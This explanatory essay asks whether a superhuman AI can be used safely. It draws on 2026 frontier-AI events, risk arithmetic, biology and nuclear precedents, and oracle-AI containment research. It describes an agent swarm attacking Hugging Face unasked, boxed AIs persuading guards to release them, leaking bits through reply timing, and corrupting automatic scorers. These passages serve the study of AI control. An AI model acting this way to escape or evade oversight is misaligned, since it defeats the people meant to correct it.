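# Can a More Powerful Digital Intelligence Be Used Safely?

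## What harms motivate caution, and what would safe use mean?

A digital intelligence is an intelligence that runs as software. The leading examples today are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train them on vast amounts of data and rent them to customers. A superintelligence would far surpass humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, but the companies closest to doing so are planning for its arrival and have begun to debate limits in public. On 30 November 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal to restrain the growth of AI capabilities, as Frank Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

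Both men also want to keep building AI because they expect great benefits from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also listed the dangers that worry him: companies losing control of AI systems, criminals and terrorists using them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and serious economic disruption. Whether people can have the benefits without the dangers depends partly on what is unusual about digital intelligence.

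### Copies, speed and numbers

Raising and training one human expert takes perhaps thirty years. Once a developer has trained a model, running another copy with all the same skills costs only the computing power. That power is fairly cheap. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges $40 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that its Claude Fable 5.2 model writes, and a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Customers who pay double get the output up to two and a half times as fast.

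Developers can also run many instances on one problem. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI tools had helped to solve part of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The effort took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, according to a Guardian figure repeated in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. If all the money was spent on running the systems, each cost about $1,500.

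These properties increase the benefits but also make the dangers more unusual. Employees have different weaknesses, but copies of a model share the same flaws, so they may all fail in the same way at the same time. A thief who steals one copy has the whole model, and deleting the original leaves the stolen copy intact.

### What frontier models can do in late 2026

By the end of November 2026 the best models had helped do some things no person had managed, but they still failed at much professional work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, after about six weeks' work with the company's Claude model. A day later the volunteer Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified all 17 million lines in *Lean verification of the Riemann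 Hypothesis* (2026). According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the result. In computer security, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. However, when *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on high-value work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, the best model scored 12%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead on that test within the month, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) rated it poor at software engineering. The commentator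 thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but often cannot work out what its user wants.

The pace of AI improvement worries Amodei more than the present level of AI capability. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in its own research, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3, and warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress. Outsiders can do little to test the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the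 evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

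If AI systems become able to make those contributions, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. People would have less time to examine each generation before the next one arrived. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow, which also makes that examination harder.

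### Misuse, loss of control, and systems that work as intended

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system. For example, a security team can use the list of 81 Firefox flaws to repair the browser, while a criminal could use it to break into the computers of everyone who has not yet installed the repair, although nobody misused these flaws. Because both uses rely on the same model skill, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. Evidence of actual misuse is harder to interpret, because victims often cannot tell what tools an intruder used. Landymore mentions a spate of hacks in late 2026 that attackers carried out, or are suspected of having carried out, with AI.

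Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot correct or stop. The closest thing to an example so far came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal) attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, and it assumes that abilities will keep rising quickly while the faults stay roughly the same. METR's figures support the first assumption better than any evidence supports the second.

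Harm can also come from systems that do exactly what their owners want. Suppose a government replaced its police analysts, censors and tax inspectors with copies of one obedient model. Even if no copy malfunctioned and the government broke no law, it would no longer need the large numbers of people rulers have always depended on, who can leak, delay or refuse. The case is hypothetical, and such concentrated power is harder to document than a hack because no single event marks its arrival. The economic disruption on Amodei's list can also come from a model that works as intended, as when an employer dismisses half the staff because the model does their work well.

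Measures that reduce one kind of harm can increase another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei agrees that competition matters but warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom on safety. Similarly, a developer that approves each customer for a dangerous tool reduces misuse but also gains the power to decide who has it.

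The categories also overlap for the most capable systems. OpenAI holds that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose behaviour matches what people intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The Riemann proof is a small, harmless example of the same problem. Mathematicians have accepted a result that none of them can fully explain, which is tolerable because a computer can check a proof line by line, but economic policies and medical strategies can't be checked that way.

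### Recoverable and irreversible harm

A harm is recoverable if society can still find out what went wrong, repair the damage and do things differently, even if the harm is terrible for its victims. An irreversible harm leaves society with no way to correct it. Examples would be an engineered disease that killed most of humanity, a regime that nobody could ever remove, or an AI system that had spread so far that nobody could switch it off.

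The cost of a harm does not determine whether it is recoverable or irreversible. Amodei's botnet would be recoverable, at enormous expense, if engineers could clean the infected machines within a few months. It would be irreversible if it infected machines faster than people could clean them and used the time to gain further advantages. Irreversible harm is easier to imagine from software than from most dangerous things because software can be copied, and one surviving copy is enough to start again.

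Engineers have made cars, aircraft and medicines safer largely by studying accidents, which works only if people are still able to study them afterwards. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this point in a dispute with Amodei. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is close but has no idea where the edge is. He thinks the driver should stop. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres per hour to 50, but after Amodei put numbers on his plans in November 2026, Häggström called that too generous and changed the 50 to 85. Amodei's case for slowing depends on developers learning as they go. He thinks that current models give researchers a rich supply of evidence about how AI systems go wrong, and that an extra year or two of study could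 greatly reduce the danger. The two disagree about whether slowing down would give developers a clearer view of the danger, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle that in advance.

### Safe use and repeated risk

Safe use here means keeping a large share of a system's benefit while holding the chance of irreversible harm below a stated level. A model that its makers never switch on poses almost no danger, but it doesn't meet this definition because it provides no benefit. Recoverable harms are subtracted from the benefit.

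A definition of safe use should state an acceptable level of risk, because otherwise nobody can check a claim of safety. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety research priorities that drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes the standard procedure. Assessors estimate how severe and how likely a harm would be, then compare the result with a threshold that triggers action. Companies tend to be vaguer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that the risks cannot be reduced to zero but says that the right choices can make them "very small". OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but its statement includes no probability. The company proposes thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Because perplexity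 measures ability, somebody still has to show how a given score relates to the chance of disaster.

The stated level must also cover all uses together. Let p be the chance that one use causes a disaster. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without disaster is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one disaster is therefore

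1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, which sounds reassuring, the total grows as follows.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Keeping the total risk below 1% across 10,000 uses would require a risk of about 1 in a million per use. Ordinary testing cannot easily show that a risk is this low. A tester who wanted 95% confidence from trials alone would need about three million of them without a failure, and if the failure were an irreversible disaster, even one during testing would be unacceptable.

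The formula makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that failures are independent, but copies of a model can share the same flaws. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 is the probability that a model has a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster the first time anyone used it. Either all the copies have the flaw or none do, so 10,000 uses carry the same total risk as one, and the formula overstates the danger. However failures are linked, the total risk can never exceed n times p, so a planner who keeps that product below the limit does not need to know how they are linked.

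The formula also treats p as fixed. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with a set probability of disaster, because training methods, safeguards and a willingness to hold a model back all change the odds. He is right that this matters. A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to 9.5% over a century and approaches certainty in the long run. If developers halved the yearly risk every year, the total would stay below 2 in 1,000 forever. But growing abilities and growing use raise the risk. The count of uses has to include every developer's systems and internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models before or without public release.

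### Where limits can go

People can limit a system at several points. They can restrict what it can reach, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. They can try to shape its goals, which is evidently difficult, given thezvi's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra pursues whatever an automated grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. They can check its output before acting on it, as the Lean volunteers did. They can also choose who uses it. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

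The remaining concern is that AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones, a wait that could grow over time.

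Every proposal of this sort should be judged by which harm it blocks, how much benefit it leaves, and what it assumes. The 14-day wait aims to prevent loss of control through recursive self-improvement and does nothing about misuse or concentrated power. It leaves nearly all the benefit, because it restricts only research on making AI more capable. It assumes that two weeks will be long enough to find whatever is wrong with a new model and decide what to do about it. Häggström finds this absurd. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. The 14-day waits would then total 84 days.

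## How have other dangerous technologies been used under limits?

Anthropic's 14-day wait has an older and longer precedent in biology. In July 1974 a committee of American scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain genetic experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. By 1981 US officials had exempted most such work from their safety rules, and bacteria were making human insulin. Nuclear power has also run under strict limits for decades, but with a worse accident record than genetic engineering.

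### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually insert it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides. After researchers reported the technique in 1972, some of them worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless gut bacterium into the cause of an epidemic. Biologists raised this concern at a conference in 1973, and the National Academy of Sciences responded by appointing a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University. Besides calling for a moratorium, the committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to set up a body to write safety rules. It also called for an international conference.

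Some scientists thought the precautions would cost too much. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier meeting that paying for safety would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, so researchers should accept some risk.

In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead behind barriers whose strength matched the estimated risk. Because estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", they wanted the strictest protection at the beginning and regular reassessment afterwards.

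The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales of containment. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good practice in a hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The biological scale depended on the bacterium. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists weakened K-12 further, for instance by making it need a nutrient that hardly exists in nature. EK3 added animal tests to confirm that the weakened strain could not survive outside the laboratory.

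Every experiment needed a level on both scales, so that each barrier would cover failures of the other. These were some of the requirements for experiments that used a mixture of unsorted fragments from an organism's DNA:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
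| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |

Primate DNA had the strictest rules because its genes, or viruses hidden among them, seemed the most likely to harm people. A laboratory could go down a step on one scale if it went up a step on the other, but by January 1977 the NIH had not certified any EK3 system, so only the few P4 laboratories could do this work. A researcher who purified a fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes could go down one step on either scale.

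The NIH also ruled out some experiments, including the transfer of genes for the most powerful toxins and the release of altered organisms into the environment. Singer concedes that P4 and strong biological containment together might have held the forbidden organisms, but the NIH deferred the experiments because a containment failure would have done so much damage.

The rules soon fell behind the evidence. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, thought the agency could have learned this earlier. He admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines lacked advice from specialists in infection. The NIH also included no procedure for changing the guidelines,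 which stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

In December 1978, the NIH revised its guidelines for recombinant DNA research, lowering many containment levels and setting up a regular process for further changes. The *E. coli* strain K-12 was the host in about 80% of all studies. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the NIH eased the rules for K-12 in January 1980 and exempted it in July 1981. By 1983, scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of altered clones without any demonstrated hazard, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

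Enforcement was weaker than this history suggests. The NIH could impose its guidelines only on scientists who took federal money. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to extend the guidelines to industry, but none became law. Most companies complied voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 of them had registered their safety committees with the NIH. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, who had known nothing about recombinant DNA, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The work then resumed with a few added restrictions. Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after the Asilomar conference, the voluntary agreements made there were already losing their influence over scientists.

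The case is good evidence that regulators can begin with strict limits and relax them as they learn. It is much weaker evidence about whether containment works, because there turned out to be very little danger to contain. If K-12 had been dangerous, thousands of laboratories would have had to follow the rules without a serious mistake, and nobody knows whether they would have done so.

### Nuclear power and the arithmetic of layers

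A company generally needs a licence from a state regulator to run a power reactor. To get one, it has to show that the plant would survive a specified set of accidents, called the design basis. Designers also rely on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause disaster. Ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, sealed metal tubes hold the pellets, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and in most designs a reinforced building surrounds the vessel. Operators also have emergency cooling, as well as control rods that slow the chain reaction. Amodei has compared a waiting period in AI development to these rods.

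Two early accidents tested these layers. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had switched off safety systems for a test, and the reactor's design made it more reactive as its cooling water boiled. The reactor had no containment building. The explosion and radiation killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and contamination spread across Europe.

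The appeal of layers is easy to see in numbers. Suppose that a plant has three barriers, that each fails 1 time in 100, and that the failures have nothing to do with one another. The chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a single cause, such as a flood, defeats all three barriers 1 time in 1,000. The total becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

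or about 1 in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and here it accounts for 99.9% of the risk. The next table shows what happens if the designers add a fourth barrier that also fails 1 time in 100.

| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers with a shared cause of failure | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Four barriers, all exposed to the shared cause | about 1 in 1,000 |
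| Four barriers, one of them immune to the shared cause | about 1 in 100,000 |

Adding a fourth copy of the same protection barely reduces the risk, but adding a mediocre barrier of a different kind cuts it a hundredfold. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal this difference. Each barrier would fail about 11 times in 1,000 trials, and the separate records would not show that one of those failures had a cause that the barriers share.

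### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's east coast and cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. The running reactors shut down as intended, and diesel generators kept the cooling pumps going. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the generators and electrical equipment. The plant lost both AC and DC power and the means to carry its heat away (Omoto, 2016, *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*). The remaining cooling systems, which could run on the reactors' own heat, then failed too. Fuel melted in three reactors, and the hydrogen it produced exploded.

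The grid, the generators and the batteries were supposed to be separate protections, but a single earthquake cut off the grid and caused the tsunami that disabled the other two. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and many still could not return four years later, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The agency found that planners had assumed a plant would never lose all its power for more than a short time, and had not considered that several reactors on one site might be in trouble at once.

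The Japan Times (2015) reported that the IAEA criticised the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, and Japanese regulators for failing to prevent the disaster although they knew that a large tsunami could hit the site. The IAEA blamed a widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable", which operators accepted and neither regulators nor the government challenged. Licensing should have added a layer of protection, but the people granting licences shared the applicants' assumption. The arithmetic above applies to institutions as well as to pumps, because a second opinion adds little when both parties share the same mistaken assumption.

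In its list of lessons, the IAEA describes defence in depth as still valid but calls for more independence and diversity among the layers, and for more effort to limit the damage once prevention has failed. Omoto adds that planners should ask what happens when an event exceeds the design basis, and how far the plant then is from the "cliff edge" where the core starts to fail.

### Escapes from laboratories

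The NIH borrowed much of its physical containment from laboratories that handled known pathogens, and some of those laboratories have leaked. Smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, it killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but a court later cleared the university of safety offences, and the route is still disputed.

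SARS, the lung disease that killed nearly 800 people in the epidemic of 2002–03, escaped from laboratories in three cities within a year of the epidemic's end. A student in Singapore caught it in September 2003 while working on a different virus, because SARS had contaminated the samples. A researcher in Taipei caught it that December after cleaning up a spill without proper protection. In Beijing in the spring of 2004, scientists at a national institute worked in an ordinary laboratory with virus they wrongly believed their colleagues had killed. Nine people fell ill in that outbreak, and the mother of one researcher died.

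The known cases are a minimum count of such escapes. Investigators noticed them partly because smallpox and SARS were no longer spreading in the places concerned, so a new case there raised suspicion of a laboratory. An escaped strain of ordinary influenza would be much harder to trace. The SARS cases all involved mistakes in procedure. In Beijing, somebody carried the virus out of the high-containment laboratory believing it was dead, so it escaped without any failure of the walls or filters.

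### How far the comparison with AI goes

Unlike a microbe or a reactor, an AI agent can look for weak points, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If three independent barriers each fail 1 time in 100, an accidental leak gets past all three on the same occasion once in a million occasions. But if an agent can attack one barrier at a time, with the same 1-in-100 chance on each attempt, and keeps whatever ground it gains, it would need only about 300 attempts to get past all three. Detecting failed attempts therefore matters much more against an agent than against a germ, because the agent can make 300 attempts only if nobody notices the first few dozen and intervenes.

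The older hazards were also easier to measure. Biologists could feed K-12 to people or animals and see whether it survived, and engineers can read a reactor's temperature and pressure. According to *Trust in Science*, the participants at Asilomar understood well how difficult it is to study a danger without creating it. They could, however, use a weakened bacterium in place of a dangerous one. Talbot points out that the inserted gene usually made up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, so what scientists knew about K-12 carried over from one experiment to the next. Developers cannot assume that what they know about one frontier model holds for a more capable successor, and METR's researchers have found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

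The third difference is commercial. A few companies are racing to build frontier models, each afraid of being overtaken within months, and neither earlier technology developed under that pressure. Governments ran or closely supervised most early reactor programmes. In biology, the NIH could threaten to withhold a scientist's grant, and companies became important only after the guidelines existed. No public funder has comparable power over the companies that build frontier models.

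These differences weaken any argument that AI must be containable because pathogens and reactors are. They are a weaker objection to the claim that similar institutions may work for AI. A licence puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and a regulator can demand that proof without first knowing how dangerous the product is. Incident reporting needs only a rule that companies disclose what went wrong and someone competent to read the disclosures. The IAEA asked plants to act promptly on what they learned from operating experience and to have that learning evaluated independently, according to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*. AI developers could do the same now, since most of their failures so far have been recoverable.

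Staged relaxation would need the most adaptation. Fredrickson's experience suggests that regulators should write down in advance how the rules will change, and should consult people outside the field that invented the technology. But the NIH was learning about a bacterium that stayed the same while the evidence accumulated. By the time an AI regulator relaxed the limits on a model after two years of good behaviour, the developer would probably have replaced it. The regulator would then have to decide how much of the evidence applied to the new model.

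## Can a superhuman system be contained and still be useful?

Containment means limiting what a system can reach and affect, whatever its goals may be. A superhuman system would be useless if people never let anything out of containment, and researchers have mostly studied the case in which they let out answers.

### An AI that only answers questions

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. A shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), covers the main methods again.

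Armstrong begins with physical limits. Engineers could put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and bury it in a concrete bunker. They would give it no machinery for building things, and a guard could destroy it with explosives. Armstrong trusts crude barriers more than clever ones, because an AI might hack an elaborate lock but has no limbs to break a wall. He thinks an AI in a good box could escape only by persuading somebody to release it.

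Armstrong expects a superintelligence to be very good at persuasion. It could promise a world without disease, play on rivalries among its guards, or supply a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. People might also come to depend on its advice so heavily that they would not dare turn it off. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five role-played games, trying over text chat to talk another person into releasing him. He reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he succeeded three times, but calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five secret conversations can show that a confident guard may give in, but not how often guards would do so or what a superhuman system could achieve.

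Armstrong therefore adds limits on communication with the oracle. People could allow it only three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that it would need much longer to persuade anyone. They could also wipe its memory after each run, which would disrupt long plans. He expects restricting its inputs to help less, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the wording of a question, and the people asking would not know how much they had revealed.

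He also suggests checking a random sample of the answers. The checkers must choose the sample after the oracle has replied, since it might answer differently if it recognised a test. If 1,000 checks turned up no errors, people could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of its answers were wrong. But if the oracle told a single lie among 100,000 answers, the same 1,000 checks would have a 99% chance of missing it.

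Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, called this kind of confinement "boxing" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists it with three other ways he considered to limit what an AI can do. Its makers could make it depend on rewards that people control, run it on poor hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down if it became too dangerous. Bostrom argued that even a very narrow communication channel could not fully guarantee safety.

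He also recognised that an oracle could do harm while working perfectly. According to Katja Grace's notes on the book, *Superintelligence 15*, he warned that the oracle's owner could misuse it, and that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI as well. Boxing is a defence against loss of control, but it does little about misuse or concentrated power, because whoever owns the box decides which questions to ask.

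Armstrong's best argument for oracles is that people could agree on how a safe one should behave. A libertarian and a communist would want very different things from an AI that ran the world, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Its designers wouldn't first have to write down a complete set of human values, which he thinks would be far harder.

### How much an answer can carry

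The size of an oracle's answer is a rough guide to how much the oracle can help or harm people. Computer scientists measure that size in bits. One bit settles a choice between two options, and each extra bit doubles the number of options, so an answer chosen from N possibilities carries log₂ N bits.

| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| A choice among eight listed options | 8 | 3 |
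| A probability to three figures | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| A ten-page plan | about 2 to the power 18,000 | about 18,000 |

The last row assumes 3,000 words of English at about one bit per character, a common estimate once predictable patterns are taken out.

A person can study all eight options before the oracle chooses one. If every option is acceptable, the worst a hostile oracle can do is pick the worst of the eight. But nobody can study every possible ten-page plan in advance, and a reader might carry out a dangerous one without understanding what it would do.

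A three-bit answer can still be worth a lot. Suppose exactly one of eight drugs works and a trial of each costs $50 million. Researchers who tested them in random order until they found it would need 4.5 trials on average, at a cost of $225 million. An accurate oracle could identify the right drug in three bits, so they would need only one trial and would save $175 million on average. But three bits could not describe a better ninth drug, as a ten-page plan could.

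The size of an answer is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, because a single bit is dangerous if people have agreed that "yes" means launching a missile. Small answers also add up. An oracle that gave 6,000 answers of 3 bits each would send as much information as the ten-page plan.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs that are meant to work however intelligent the oracle is. They treat the oracle as an agent that chooses whichever output brings it the most reward. They assume that the box itself is perfect, that escape would bring the highest reward, and that at least one message would lead people to release the oracle. An oracle free to send any message would send that one. The low-bandwidth oracle cannot send it, because people allow only short answers or answers from a list. The counterfactual oracle could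 send it but would gain nothing by doing so.

Take an investor who wants to know which of eight companies' shares will do best next week. She writes the list and satisfies herself that no name on it could lead to the oracle's release. The oracle picks a name. She decides what to buy, waits a week, ranks the eight companies by how their shares did, and gives the oracle the reward

R = (8 − r) / (8 − 1)

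where r is the rank of the company it picked. The best performer earns it 1, the third-best earns 5/7, or about 0.71, and the worst earns 0. That ends the episode, and the design requires that the oracle care about nothing beyond it. An oracle that cared about later rewards could spread a dangerous message over many answers that were each harmless.

The investor reads the answer before the week is over, so the answer can affect the result. Suppose Alder is the favourite, with a 30% chance of coming first without a tip and 40% with one. Birch, a tiny company, has a 5% chance, but a public tip would attract enough buyers to raise that to 90%. The oracle is more likely to be right if it names Birch, but it would then be causing the outcome more than predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The investor's question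 would come close if she kept the tip to herself and traded only small sums.

The design can also handle some questions that have no obvious right answer. A funder could ask which project on a list is most likely to succeed, then fund both the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its project turned out, and the funder's judgement of that could be entirely subjective.

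Longer answers are harder to get safely. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 options, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to specify. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. If they can judge the halves only together, each oracle could supply part of a 10-bit message that gets both of them released.

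An oracle can also send information through unintended channels, such as the timing of its replies. If it could reply in any one of 32 seconds, its choice could convey 5 extra bits, so its operators should release every answer at a fixed time.

The main drawback is that people can only get answers they were able to list. They could not ask for a proof, a vaccine design or a treaty, except through a long series of small choices that they could check one at a time. They must also know that every option is safe, which they probably do for eight drugs that are going into careful trials anyway, but may not for eight complete economic policies.

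### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle can give longer answers because Armstrong and O'Rourke control its reward instead of its vocabulary. They reward it only when people never see its answer, such as a forecast of hospital admissions for flu.

1. Officials ask how many people hospitals will admit over the next 60 days.
2. The oracle writes down a number. A random device then decides whether anyone will see it, and hides it, say, once in 100 times.
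3. If the device hides the number, nobody reads it. An automatic system waits 60 days, compares the number with hospital records, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do officials read the number.

The reward follows a proper scoring rule, which is one that pays best on average when a forecaster states the true expected value. A common rule deducts the square of the error, (F − o)², where F is the real figure and o is the forecast. Suppose the oracle thinks that, if nobody sees its forecast, 8,000 and 12,000 admissions are equally likely. Its expected value is 10,000. Counting in thousands, these are its expected deductions:

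| Forecast | If the answer stays hidden | Over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 12,000 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 30,000 | 404 | 4.04 |

Suppose a forecast of 30,000 would frighten officials into giving the oracle control of the hospitals. They would see that forecast in 99 cases out of 100, but in all of those the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. In the remaining case nobody sees the forecast and the oracle is heavily penalized for it, so it does best by answering honestly.

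This arrangement forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast. If officials respond to the forecast of 10,000 admissions by vaccinating widely, there might be only 6,000. The forecast would be useful as a warning, but it would not predict how many beds they would need after the campaign.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the difference between hidden and public forecasts with a small neural network that predicted profits for 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 25 for the best company down to 0. When people did see it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. With training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not.

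An oracle rewarded for public accuracy could have earned a higher reward in this imaginary market by announcing 10.5. The company would then have earned 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, exactly as forecast, because the forecast itself would have raised its profits. The counterfactual design gives up that accuracy so that the oracle has no reason to move the market.

Hiding answers has drawbacks. The oracle learns only from the hidden cases, so if 1 in 100 answers is hidden, it learns from only one question in every hundred. When the device hides an answer, people have to do without it. If they went to another oracle instead, the first one might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer. Somebody must also find out the truth in each hidden case. For example, a question about whether a treatment works gets a useful reply only if researchers would test the treatment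 whenever the answer stayed hidden. Running one trial for every hundred answers is still worthwhile.

The design cannot help with anything that only a human reader can judge, such as a theory of justice. It could work for a mathematical proof, which a machine could score while it stays hidden from people. The automatic scorer also has to be secure, because an oracle that could corrupt it would have a strong incentive to do so.

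| Question | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
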